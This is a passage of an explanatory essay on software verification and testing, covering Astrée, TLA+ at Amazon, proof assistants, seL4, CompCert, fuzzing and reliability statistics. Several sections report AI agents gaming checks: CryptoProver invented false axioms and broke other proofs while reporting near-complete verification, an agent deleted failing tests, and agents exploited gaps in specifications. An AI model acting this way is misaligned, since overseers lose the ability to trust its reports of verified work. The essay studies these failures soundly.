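In November 2001, researchers at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris began work on Astrée, an analyser that tries to prove that C programs have no run-time errors. These errors include dividing by zero, reading outside an array and arithmetic overflow, which led to the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket. *A Static Analyzer for Large Safety-Critical Software* (Blanchet, Cousot and colleagues, 2003) explains that false alarms had to be rare because, if 5% of the checks in a program of a few hundred thousand lines raised them, clearing them by hand would take several person-years.

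They began with a program that had run for ten years without a run-time error, so that nearly every alarm would be false, and traced the alarms to their causes. They then extended the analyser to record more than intervals, including bounds on x + y and x − y and links between yes/no variables and numbers. With intervals alone, the analyser raises a false alarm when, for example, a program stores whether x is zero and checks the stored answer before dividing by x.

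The main program that Blanchet and colleagues studied had 132,000 lines. Their earlier analyser raised 1,200 false alarms on it, but the improved one raised only 11, or 3 on some versions. École Normale Supérieure's *The Astrée Static Analyzer* reports that in November 2003 Astrée proved the main flight-control software of the Airbus A340, also 132,000 lines, free of run-time errors. The analysis took 1 hour 20 minutes on a PC.

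*Astrée* (2007) describes how two Airbus engineers, Delmas and Souyris, used the tool to analyse a control program of about 200,000 lines. Each run took six hours, and the first raised 467 alarms. Many came from one piece of code whose estimated ranges grew by a factor of 200 or more at each use. The tool's developers added an option to widen less often, which cut the total to 327. The engineers then had Astrée analyse each position in certain lookup tables separately, and 11 alarms remained.

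One of these was, in their words, "obviously not a false alarm". The program checked that two hardware readings were large enough, then read them again to divide by their sum. The hardware could change the readings in between, so the sum could be zero. This resembles the fault in the flag example, where a process acts on a value that may have changed since it was read. Delmas and Souyris eventually reduced the number of alarms to zero. They had to investigate every alarm because Astrée assumes that the program stops at an error, so one alarm can hide others later in the program.

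The method also worked on a larger program of the same kind, the flight-control code of the A380. Cousot (2007) puts the code at a million lines, and the IEEE Control Systems Society (IEEE CSS, 2019) reports that Astrée analysed it in 14 hours with no false alarms.

This precision comes from specialising in one family of programs. Astrée does not accept programs that request memory as they run or contain functions that call themselves, and *Static Analysis of Run-Time Errors in Embedded Real-Time Parallel C Programs* (2012) acknowledges that Astrée can't analyse most C programs both precisely and efficiently. Programs with several simultaneous processes are harder to analyse. A successor, AstréeA, targeted avionics software of 1.6 million lines. After four years, it could analyse all the lines, but with many alarms, according to *INS*, a project description from the French national research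 agency (ANR).

### TLA+ at Amazon

Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud-computing business, has used model checking since 2011 to find faults in designs, often before anyone writes the code. Its engineers describe a design in TLA+, a language that Leslie Lamport based on sets and logic, and a program called TLC searches the design's reachable states. The description also includes what can go wrong, such as network errors, crashes and operator mistakes.

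*How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (Newcombe et al., 2015) describes a check of DynamoDB, a database that keeps copies of customers' data in several data centres. The engineer who designed its copying and recovery mechanisms had tested them with simulated network failures, put them under heavy load for long periods and written informal proofs. He then wrote a description of them in TLA+ in a couple of weeks and ran TLC on ten machines. TLC found that a particular sequence of failures and recoveries, mixed with other activity, could lose data.

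The shortest trace that showed the fault had 35 steps. Design reviews, code reviews and tests had all missed the fault. With only two possible events at each step, there would be about 34 billion sequences of that length, and a tester would have little reason to try the right one. Even rare events happen often in a service of this size. Amazon's storage service S3 was regularly handling 1.1 million requests a second by 2013, so an event that affects one request in a billion would happen about every 15 minutes.

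In another case, TLC took seconds to find a fault that had been discovered only after months of testing. When the engineer added the repair that his team had already designed and reviewed, TLC found another trace in which the fault still occurred, but a stronger repair passed the check.

By 2015 engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS) had used TLA+ on ten large systems, and new users typically needed two or three weeks to get useful results. A search of the company's code found more than 100 TLA+ models, according to slides from AWS (2023). But Brooker and Desai (2025) report in *Systems Correctness Practices at Amazon Web Services* that many engineers struggled with the language because it looks more like mathematics than programming. Many teams now use P, which describes a design as a set of machines that send each other messages. The S3 team used P when changing the service so that a read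 always returns the latest data, and removed several design faults early.

Model checking has also made systems faster, because engineers can check whether a risky shortcut breaks anything. Models written in P and TLA+ helped engineers working on Aurora, another Amazon database, reduce the number of network round trips needed to confirm a transaction across several machines from two to one and a half.

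AWS turned its attention to AI agents in 2026. In the introduction to an interview with Byron Cook, who founded the AWS automated reasoning group, Software Engineering Daily (2026) described the need to define, enforce and verify what agents are allowed to do. Computer Weekly's *AWS bets big on Lean programming language to bring mathematical guarantees* reports that AWS is also promoting Lean for this purpose. Lean is a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

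### When the model is not the code

Engineers who learn about TLA+ usually ask how they can know that the finished code follows the design they checked. Newcombe and colleagues answer, "we do not know". TLC checks only the model, so a programmer can still introduce the flag fault while implementing a correct design.

AWS built a tool called PObserve in 2023 to narrow this gap. It checks whether the P model allows what the real system did, as recorded in tests or in use. This can reveal that the code has departed from the design, but only in runs that have already happened.

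The gap is smaller for computer chips. Emerson and colleagues explain that tools can generate an exact model from a circuit's description fairly easily, which is probably why model checking succeeded early with hardware. For software, someone must first define precisely what every instruction in the programming language does, then simplify the result enough to search it.

A TLA+ check usually covers a system of limited size, such as three servers and a few messages. For one part of DynamoDB, engineers chose a size large enough to give them high confidence, but the check could still miss a fault that occurs only with more servers. In some cases, mathematicians can prove that checking one size is enough to cover all sizes.

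The model also contains only the events and interactions that engineers thought to include. Intel used TLA+ on its processors. According to an account reproduced in *Industrial Use of TLA+*, a page on Lamport's website, one design fault reached the finished chips in the areas that Intel had formally checked before writing the detailed circuit description. The engineers had accepted an unfounded claim that the logic involved would never interact with certain other parts of the processor.

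Some failures break none of the properties that engineers usually check. If a server pauses briefly, its users' software may give up waiting and send the requests again, and the extra load slows the server further. The server can stay overloaded long after the pause ends. Every request might still get an answer eventually, but the service is useless in the meantime. In 2015, Newcombe and colleagues knew of no practical way to predict such failures from a model. Ten years later, Brooker and Desai ranked them among the most important causes of cloud outages. AWS now studies them with simulations, though the tools are still at an early stage.

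Astrée analyses the source code directly, so it doesn't need a separate model. Blanchet and colleagues argued that writing a faithful model by hand could take longer than writing the program, and could easily hide errors. Users still have to supply the ranges of the sensor inputs and a limit on how long the program runs. Delmas and Souyris also replaced the sine and cosine functions with a statement that their results lie between −1 and 1, and rewrote or removed some routines that weren't in C. If any of these assumptions is wrong, the proof may not apply to the aircraft. The proof also covers only run-time errors, so a program that ignored the pilot's commands could still pass.

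## What does a proof of correct software guarantee?

To prove that a program gives the right answers, and not only that it has no run-time errors, someone first has to state what the right answers are. In 1969 the British computer scientist Tony Hoare, building on Robert Floyd's work, published a notation for this:

{P} C {Q}

A proof that code C is correct guarantees that if the precondition P is true when C starts, and C finishes, then the postcondition Q is true at the end.

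### Binary search

Binary search looks for a number t in a sorted list a of n numbers by repeatedly halving the part of the list where t could be:

1. Set low to 0 and high to n − 1, the first and last positions in the list.
2. If low is greater than high, report "absent" and stop.
3. Set mid to (low + high)/2, rounded down.
4. If a[mid] is t, return mid and stop. If a[mid] is less than t, set low to mid + 1. If it is greater, set high to mid − 1. Go back to step 2.

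The precondition is that the list is in ascending order. The postcondition is that any position the program returns contains t, and that the program reports "absent" only if t is nowhere in the list.

Steps 2 to 4 may repeat any number of times, so the proof uses a loop invariant, a statement that is true before every pass. Here the invariant is "if t is in the list, it is somewhere from position low to position high".

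- At the start, low to high is the whole list, so the invariant is true.
- Each pass keeps it true. If a[mid] is less than t, so is everything before it, and the program can safely discard all those positions. The same reasoning works in the other direction.
- If low passes high, there are no positions left, so t is not in the list.
- The program always finishes, because mid is between low and high and every pass therefore shortens the range.

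This argument covers sorted lists of every length. Jon Bentley included a proof of this kind in his book *Programming Pearls*, and programmers used the method for decades. In 2006 Joshua Bloch, who had written the version in Java's standard library, reported that both his program and Bentley's were wrong.

The fault is in step 3. A 32-bit integer can't exceed 2,147,483,647. If low is 1.2 billion and high is 1.5 billion, their sum should be 2.7 billion, but on the machine it wraps round to −1,594,967,296. Then mid is about −797 million, which is not a position in the list. The proof is valid for mathematical integers, where mid always lies between low and high, but not for machine integers. Only lists of more than 2^30 items (about 1.07 billion) can trigger the fault, so it went unnoticed in Java for about nine years. Programmers can avoid it by computing mid as low + (high − low)/2, or by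 adding a precondition that limits the length of the list.

### Proof assistants and their kernels

People easily overlook a step like this when they write proofs by hand. A proof assistant is a program that checks every step. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) lists Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle and Lean among the established ones. The user states a theorem and gives commands called tactics, such as "use induction on n", which build a detailed proof. A small program called the kernel then checks this proof against the rules of the logic. Tactics can safely be long, complicated and even faulty, because the kernel rejects any invalid proof they produce. *Why Lean?* (de Moura, 2026), by Lean's creator, points out that Lean also has several independently written kernels, so users can check the same proof with more than one.

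A kernel can have faults too. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, explains that Lean's kernel failed to check one part of a data-type definition, which let users prove 0 = 1. Anything follows from a contradiction, so the kernel would accept any statement. An independent checker, Nanoda, also accepted the false proof. Another researcher traced the fault within three days, and de Moura submitted a repair the same day. Exploiting the fault took deliberately malicious code, but de Moura expects more such cases because AI systems are good at finding them.

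Users can also choose to trust more than the kernel. Lean has a shortcut that runs compiled code and accepts the result as a proof step, which means trusting the compiler. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), from the security company Trail of Bits, describes a text operation for which the compiled code and Lean's own definition gave different answers. The company's researchers used this contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. Lean can list the assumptions behind any theorem, and here the list included the shortcut, so anyone relying on a proof should read that list as well as the theorem.

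### seL4 and CompCert

Two projects from the 2000s showed that people could verify useful software this way. One was seL4, a microkernel with about 10,000 lines of C. A microkernel is the central part of an operating system that controls access to memory and the processor. A team in Sydney completed the main proof in 2009, with more than 100,000 lines of Isabelle. The project took about 20 person-years, 11 of them on the proofs for seL4 itself and most of the rest on tools and methods.

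The theorem is that

behaviours(C code) ⊆ behaviours(specification).

A proof of correctness shows that the code never does anything the specification doesn't allow. This makes the specification an over-approximation of the code, so engineers can prove safety properties using the specification alone, which is much simpler.

The original proof assumed that the compiler, the start-up code, some hand-written assembly code and the hardware worked correctly. *Provably Trustworthy Systems* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues) describes later work that extends the proof to the binary code the processor runs, so the proof no longer assumes that the compiler is correct.

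CompCert, by Xavier Leroy and colleagues in France, is a compiler that translates C programs into machine instructions. It took about 3 person-years and 42,000 lines of Rocq, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). Its theorem says that if CompCert turns a source program S into an output program T without reporting an error, and S has no undefined behaviour, then

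behaviours(T) ⊆ behaviours(S).

A behaviour here consists of the program's inputs and outputs, and whether it finishes. Undefined behaviour means actions to which C gives no meaning, such as reading outside an array. The theorem doesn't apply if the source program can take any such action. The theorem also allows the compiler to reject programs, so a compiler that rejected everything would satisfy it. Only use and testing can show that CompCert accepts the programs people want to compile.

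### Faults in verified software

Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah tested these claims about CompCert with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions, and compared their output. If two outputs differed, at least one compiler was wrong. By 2011 they had reported more than 325 faults, including many in the widely used compilers GCC and LLVM.

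They also found faults in CompCert, but in parts that the proof didn't cover, such as the front end, which translates C into the simpler language where the proof started. After Leroy's team fixed these, about six CPU-years of testing found no program that CompCert's development version compiled wrongly. Every other compiler they tested compiled at least one program wrongly.

In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified distributed systems, in which several computers cooperate by exchanging messages. They found 16 faults, some of which crashed servers or gave users wrong results. Eleven were in the unverified code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk, three were in specifications and two were in the verification tools. They found none in the rules for exchanging messages, which are the hardest part to get right and which the systems' developers had proved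 correct.

A test in 2026 had a similar result. AI agents had written and verified lean-zip, a Lean version of the zlib compression library. One of its main theorems is that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte returns the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a researcher had an AI agent attack the code with fuzzing, which means running it on huge numbers of automatically altered inputs. The researcher first removed the theorems and documentation, because the agent might have given up if it knew the code was verified. Sixteen fuzzers made 105.8 million runs in about 19 hours.

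They found no memory fault in the proved code, but two faults elsewhere:

- The archive reader took the size of a compressed file from the archive's own header without checking it. A 156-byte archive claiming to contain several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash. None of the project's theorems covered this module.
- Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every Lean program relies on, reserved 24 + n bytes to store n bytes of data. If n is 2^64 − 1, the sum wraps round to 23, so the program could write far beyond the space it had reserved.

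The runtime fault is the same kind of mistake as the midpoint error in binary search, and it affected every version of Lean 4 at the time. *The Lean Language Reference* (2026), from Lean FRO, the non-profit that develops Lean, records a repair on 14 April.

This is good evidence about memory faults but weaker evidence about the theorems. Lean's type system prevents many memory faults even in programs that nobody has proved correct, and the fuzzing mainly tested for crashes and memory errors, not for data that came back changed.

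### Can a specification be wrong for years?

Cryspen, which sells verified cryptography, maintains a library called libcrux. It includes ML-KEM, a US standard for agreeing on secret keys that is designed to resist quantum computers. In February 2026 another company, Symbolic Software, published five vulnerabilities in libcrux and two related libraries. In one, a 32-bit counter could wrap round to zero, so the software would reuse numbers that must be used only once. An attacker could then read or forge messages.

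Cryspen replied a week later. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* quotes the reply as stating, "So far, no bugs have been found in the verified code". Cryspen placed one fault in a fallback for a platform-specific instruction and another in an unverified wrapper around verified code. The post uses the name CE Labs, but in another version Symbolic Software (2026) names the company as Cryspen. Symbolic Software objected that the reply left out the most serious vulnerabilities, including the counter, and reported three more faults in libcrux's specifications and proofs:

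- The specification for decompressing a number adds 1,664 to round the result, which is the right amount for compression but not for decompression. With one-bit numbers, zero decompresses to 832 instead of 0.
- The specification for encryption adds polynomials written in two different forms without first converting one of them.
- A supporting lemma claims that numbers ranging from 0 to 4,095 all fit in a single bit.

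In the first two cases, the program is correct but its specification is wrong. The two don't match, so a sound checker would have rejected the proof and exposed the mistake, contrary to Symbolic Software's argument that a completed proof would only have shown that the program matched the wrong definition. According to Symbolic Software, the mistake wasn't exposed this way because the project's default settings accept the proofs for these modules without checking them, while the project's documentation lists the modules as fully verified.

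Cryspen can fairly say that none of these three faults makes the program give a wrong answer. But code is not verified if nobody has run the check, and people who chose libcrux because of its documentation had less assurance than they thought.

### What AI changes

Microsoft is verifying its version of ML-KEM in SymCrypt, the cryptographic library used in Windows. Engineers write ordinary Rust code, and a tool called Aeneas translates it into Lean. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes the theorem for one function, which transforms a list of 256 numbers. The theorem is that if the list represents a valid polynomial, the function returns the same result as the mathematical definition in the standard. Complete proofs exist for the ML-KEM and SHA-3 code in preview builds of Windows. These proofs rely on small handwritten models of some processor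 instructions, which people have to review.

AI agents write most of these proofs and repair them when the code changes. They also help draft the specifications, which follow the standard closely enough for people to compare the two line by line. The specifications are runnable programs, so engineers can try them on the standard's official test cases. These tests would probably have exposed the wrong rounding in libcrux's specification. Microsoft reports that work that once took specialists months can now go much faster, but gives no figures.

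A method described in Nanjing University's *Recent Research Progress* (2026) automatically proves 77% of the theorems from seL4, although people had already formulated those theorems.

Sun, Fong and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries*, verified curve25519-dalek, a library of mathematical operations that the Signal messenger uses. They did not verify Signal's protocol, which sets out how two phones exchange keys and messages. In its article on the paper, Inc. Russia nevertheless reported that an AI tool had verified the protocol in half a day for less than $500, when the same job had taken three specialists five months.

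Their system, CryptoProver, took 11.4 hours and $466.99 of AI use. People first supplied the contracts (preconditions and postconditions) for the library's public functions, a collection of trusted mathematical facts, and the order in which to prove things. The AI wrote the rest, including the contracts for internal functions. Sun and colleagues warn that the two times are not directly comparable, because five months is the calendar length of the earlier project and 11.4 hours leaves out the preparation. The result covers whether the functions compute the right values, but not whether the cryptography is secure or whether an attacker could learn a key by timing the program.

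An earlier version of CryptoProver reported 97.1% of the library's proof obligations complete. The researchers audited the result and found that 11 proofs relied on axioms, or unproved assumptions, that the AI had made up. Ten of these were false. One stated that any string of bytes was the compressed form of any point on the curve. Five other proofs broke proofs elsewhere in the library.

The AI's instructions had forbidden both practices, but no program enforced those rules. The AI never broke the one rule that a program did enforce, which was against changing the specification being proved. The researchers then added automatic checks that reject new axioms and damage to other modules. These checks block only the kinds of cheating the researchers thought of. The researchers also had the AI start afresh more often, because the false axioms had appeared in long sessions. With a fresh start,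 the same model proved corrected versions of all 11 claims for $45.

In April, the Beneficial AI Foundation and Lean FRO announced Signal Shot, a challenge to verify all of Signal, including both the protocol and the app (Bhargavan, 2026, *Software Verification in Lean*). The Beneficial AI Foundation plans to start with abstract models of the protocols and, separately, with individual functions in the code, and then connect the two. Much work remains, and Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* explains that the company's proofs for Signal cover only the core of one new component.

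### Writing the right specification

Suppose a programmer specifies a sorting program by requiring its output to be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification. The programmer also has to require the output to contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times. Such requirements are easy to leave out because no reasonable person would write a program that violates them, but an automated search might produce one.

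Will Wilson, who runs the software-testing company Antithesis, compares older tools that generated programs from specifications to "evil genies", which grant exactly what someone asked for rather than what they wanted. In Signals and Threads' *Why Testing is Hard and How to Fix it* (2026), he argues that language models are better because they learned from people trying to be helpful. But running a model in a loop until it passes a strict check makes it more like those genies again. Wilson has seen an AI coding agent delete the tests when it couldn't pass them.

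AI agents have written proved code that is wrong. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes agents that wrote and verified security software in Ada/SPARK, a language for critical systems. One encoder passed its proofs although it was correct for only one of the settings it should have supported. A key-derivation function also passed every proof even though parts of its calculation were swapped.

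Most software doesn't even have a formal specification, as Keles points out. Cryptography is unusually easy to specify because public standards define what each function should compute. Tweag (2026), a software consultancy, describes an experiment in which a person wrote specifications and an AI wrote the code and proofs. The core of the program, a SAT solver, had a simple specification, but the parts that read its input files and commands did not. This was considerably faster than writing the program and proofs by hand, but no faster than writing just the program.

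People can check a specification by running it on examples, as Microsoft does, by proving that it has consequences they expect, or by asking outsiders to look for errors in it. *Formally Verifying a Compiler Using Automated Research*, from the investment firm Paradigm, describes a verified part of a compiler for Ethereum programs. This part took about 1,700 hours of AI work and cost around $150,000, and no person read or wrote any of the code. But Paradigm found that people still had to judge which changes to the specification were acceptable, because the agents tended to drift from its purpose or exploit gaps in it. The source language, Solidity, has no official formal specification, so Paradigm wrote one and invited the public to find programs for which it gives the wrong behaviour.

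June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who worked on seL4 and now run the verification company Proofcraft, are particularly worried about AI-written specifications, which they warn can give developers a false sense of security, according to Inc. Russia. CryptoProver partly avoids this problem. Its AI writes only internal specifications, and the proof must still establish the public contracts that people wrote, so it fails if an internal specification is too weak. There is no similar protection against a mistake in the public contracts.

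If AI writes the proofs and the kernel checks them, people can concentrate on the specification. seL4's simplest specification has about 3,000 lines, compared with more than 100,000 lines of proof. That is still a lot to read, and readers have to notice omissions as well as errors. Metz writes in The New York Times that designers can't anticipate everything that will happen once people start using an application.

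According to Inc. Russia, Wilson also points out that a proof doesn't protect against hardware failures or users' mistakes, and says that Antithesis spent millions of dollars on formal verification and its own tests then found more faults in the code. Antithesis sells testing, so it has an interest in this argument, but the results from CompCert, the distributed systems and lean-zip also support testing verified software.

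Supporters of verification accept part of this. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, agrees that verification won't solve every problem but considers it an important defence against cyberattacks. Ilya Sergey, chief scientist of the verification company &Truth, compares it to the calculations engineers make before building a bridge. Wilson said on Signals and Threads that proof is the right choice for some problems, and that for others programmers should try every input instead. A function that takes a single 32-bit number has only about 4.3 billion possible inputs.

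## What can testing show, and how much is enough?

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote in an essay published in 1972 that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that the same essay allows an exception for functions with a finite set of inputs, where trying every input proves the function correct. Wilson's 32-bit function is one example. Most programs have far too many inputs for that, so testers try only a sample.

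Testers may want to find faults so that programmers can fix them, or to estimate how often a system will fail in use. Testers looking for faults should choose inputs that are likely to break the program, however strange, while those estimating a failure rate need inputs in the proportions in which users will supply them.

### Code coverage

Suppose a function takes a 32-bit number x and returns

100 / (5x − 999,999,995).

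Only one of the 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) possible values, 199,999,999, makes the divisor zero and crashes the program. A million random tests therefore have about a 1 in 4,300 chance of finding the fault.

Coverage measures how much of a program a set of tests has exercised. Line coverage is the share of lines the tests have run, and branch coverage is the share of yes/no outcomes they have produced at the program's decisions. A single test with x = 1 achieves 100% line and branch coverage of this function. Low coverage is more informative than high coverage, because tests provide no evidence about lines they never run.

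Some measures are stricter. For the most critical aircraft software, the standard DO-178B requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If a lift's motor may start only when the doors are shut, a button is lit and the car isn't overloaded, four tests are enough, one in which all three conditions hold and three in which exactly one fails. Covering every path through a program is usually impossible, since thirty yes/no decisions in a row create about a billion paths. No measure of code coverage can reveal a check that the programmer forgot to write, because the missing check has no code to run.

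In 2014 Laura Inozemtseva and Reid Holmes generated 31,000 sets of tests for five large Java programs and counted how many small, deliberately planted faults each set detected. Sets with more tests covered more code and detected more faults. But among sets of the same size, coverage was only weakly or moderately related to the number of faults detected. A team that adds tests just to reach a coverage target may therefore gain little.

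### Combinations and properties

Many failures happen only when several conditions occur together, such as a particular browser, a full disk and a lost connection. Between 2001 and 2004, Rick Kuhn and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) used fault reports to count the factors needed to trigger each failure.

| Factors needed | Medical devices | Web browser | Web server | NASA database |
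|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 29% | 42% | 68% |
| 2 or fewer | 97% | 76% | 70% | 93% |
| 3 or fewer | 99% | 95% | 89% | 98% |
| 4 or fewer | 100% | 97% | 96% | 100% |
| 6 or fewer | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Combinatorial testing uses this pattern. A system with 34 on/off switches has about 17 billion settings, but 33 well-chosen tests can cover all eight combinations of every three switches. So few are needed because each test covers one combination for each of the 5,984 groups of three.

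The NIST figures come from faults that people had noticed, so they may undercount failures that occur only when many factors combine. Testers also have to pick a few representative values for each factor. The division fault depends on only one factor, but nobody would think to include 199,999,999 among the test values.

Property-based testing generates the values automatically. Koen Claessen and John Hughes introduced it in 2000 with a tool called QuickCheck. Instead of writing down inputs and expected answers, the programmer states a property that should hold for every input. For a sorting program, this could be that the output is in ascending order and contains the same items as the input. The tool tries many random lists, and if one fails, it keeps removing and simplifying items as long as the failure persists. A failing list of 200 numbers might shrink to two, which makes the cause much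 easier to see. (Csmith avoided the need for expected answers in another way, by comparing compilers with each other.)

### Fuzzers, solvers and simulators

Early fuzzers fed programs random data, which many programs reject at the first check. Modern ones use coverage as feedback:

1. Start with a few sample inputs.
2. Copy one of them and alter it at random.
3. Run the program on the copy and record which branches it takes.
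4. Save the copy for engineers if the program crashes, and add it to the samples if it reached a new branch.
5. Go back to step 2, often thousands of times a second.

Suppose a program accepts only files that begin with a certain four-byte marker. If the program checks all four bytes at once, a fuzzer making random changes has to get all 32 bits right together. If the program checks them one at a time, each correct byte opens a new branch, so the fuzzer keeps that input and builds on it. Trying every value for each byte in turn would take at most 256 tries per byte, or 1,024 in all. By May 2025, Google's free fuzzing service, OSS-Fuzz, had helped find and fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs across 1,000 open-source projects.

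This kind of feedback doesn't help find the division fault. Every value of x follows the same branch until the program crashes, so the feedback can't guide the fuzzer closer to the fault.

Symbolic execution finds this fault at once. The tool runs the program with x as an unknown and records what must be true of x for each path and each possible error. Here it uses a constraint solver to check whether 5x − 999,999,995 can equal zero, and finds that it does when x is 199,999,999. In 2008 Cristian Cadar and colleagues tried their tool, KLEE, on a standard set of Unix utilities. The tests it generated in 89 hours covered 84.5% of the code, compared with 67.7% for the tests developers had written over 15 years. KLEE also found three faults that had gone unnoticed for all that time.

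Like path coverage, symbolic execution is limited by the number of paths, which can double with every decision. It also fails if the equations are too hard for the solver. For example, if the program compares a cryptographic hash of x with a stored value, the solver may have to reverse a function that cryptographers designed to be irreversible.

Faults that depend on timing need a different approach, because running the same input again may not reproduce them. In deterministic simulation, engineers run all the parts of a distributed system inside one simulator that controls the clock, the network and the order of events. The simulator derives every random choice from one starting number, so the engineers can replay any failure by reusing that number. The simulator can also skip idle time, so a day of simulated network failures may take only minutes. Wilson worked with this method at the database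 company FoundationDB before starting Antithesis.

Testers can also look for errors that occur more often than the failures they can cause. Pezzè and Young recommend having programs follow a locking rule when they share data, then checking whether every access follows it. A process that changes data without the lock breaks the rule every time, even if it collides with another process only once a year.

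### What AI has changed

People used to do the most skilled work in these methods, which was choosing the properties, writing the code that connects a fuzzer to a program, and deciding where to look. AI systems now do much of this. In August 2025 the US research agency DARPA held the final of a contest for automated systems that find and repair faults in open-source software. The finalists' systems found 54 faults that the organisers had planted and 18 that were already in the software, at an average cost of about $152 per task.

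In 2025, Muhammad Maaz and colleagues had an AI agent write and run property-based tests for 100 Python packages. They checked a sample of its bug reports and judged 56% to be valid. One real fault was in NumPy, a widely used numerical library, where a function sometimes returned negative numbers from a probability distribution that contains only positive ones.

In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a 16-year-old fault in FFmpeg, a program that decodes video. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without triggering the fault, which requires a single frame with 65,536 slices. This is a real example of the problem with coverage, because the tools had reached the line but never with the input that makes it fail.

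Reports from AI tools can also waste people's time. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl data-transfer project, ended its cash rewards for reporting vulnerabilities in January 2026 because it was receiving so many worthless AI-written reports. In 2025, though, he had made about 50 fixes from one researcher's AI-assisted list.

Even when a tool finds many faults, nobody knows how many it has missed. Planting faults and counting how many the tool finds gives a rough estimate, but real faults may be harder to find.

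### The rule of three

Suppose a system has passed 10,000 tests without a failure. If each run fails with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of n clean runs is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value for which a clean record this long would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

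p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, if a system completes n independent test runs without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. After 10,000 clean runs, the bound is about 3 failures in 10,000. For a service that people use a billion times a day, this would allow 300,000 failures a day. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the tests can't establish that. Ruling out an average of more than one failure a day, at the same level of confidence, would take three billion clean runs.

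The 95% means that if p were above the bound, a clean record this long would turn up less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that p has a 95% chance of being below the bound. That chance would depend on what people had reason to believe before the tests.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, prefer to include those earlier beliefs explicitly. For an observer who starts with no information about the failure rate, they calculate the chance that a system will run for another t hours after t₀ clean hours as

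t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 hours without a failure, such an observer should give the system an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours, but only about one chance in a million of lasting another billion.

### One failure in a billion hours

A billion hours matters because a common requirement for critical aircraft systems is fewer than 10^-9 catastrophic failures an hour. Littlewood and Strigini cite an estimate that, even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. Each aircraft also has many critical systems.

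Showing with 95% confidence that a system meets this requirement takes 3 × 10^9 hours of failure-free operation, or about 340,000 years, by the rule of three. Even a 50% chance of running another billion hours without failure requires a billion failure-free hours first, or about 114,000 years, under Littlewood and Strigini's formula.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli at NASA, works out a stricter case, in which the chance of failure on a ten-hour flight can be at most 10^-9. A system that just met this limit would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the wait to 114 years, but Butler and Finelli noted that the cost rarely allows more than ten copies.

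Standards have not solved this problem. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding safety level, but also says that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is difficult. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recalled their earlier complaint that DO-178B required a very low failure probability and then accepted other, insufficient evidence. Some practitioners conclude that numerical targets for software are a waste of effort. Littlewood and Strigini disagree, because deciding which practices give better assurance means asking how often the resulting systems have accidents.

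### 275 million miles

The same calculation applies to self-driving cars. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, starts from the American death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher, self-driving cars would have to cover 3 / (1.09 × 10^-8), or about 275 million miles, without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

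This is the easiest case, and other questions take much longer to answer:

| What the test should show | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, with no failures in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles |
| The rate is 20% lower than for human drivers | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles |

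The second row requires so many miles because measuring a rate to within 20% takes about 96 events. If the cars really are 20% safer, the distance in the third row gives the test an 80% chance of detecting it. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe just by driving them before release.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has now driven about this far. It had covered more than 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. At its recent pace of about 50 million miles a quarter, it would have passed 275 million in July.

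But this doesn't complete Kalra and Paddock's test, which requires zero deaths. In January 2025 a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and one person died. The Waymo didn't cause the crash, but the human death rate also includes deaths regardless of fault. Under Kalra and Paddock's formula for tests with failures, one death raises the required distance to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 578 million. Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately because it says its mileage is still too low for statistical significance.

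The evidence on more common events is much stronger. Waymo reports that over 220.6 million miles to March 2026, its cars had 94% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths (47 fewer) than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 82% fewer crashes with any injury. Waymo made the comparison itself, but it used crash reports that the US government requires, and it publishes the data so others can repeat the calculation. Cars that are in fewer serious crashes are probably in fewer fatal ones too, but this hasn't been measured directly in the miles driven so far.

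### When do clean runs count?

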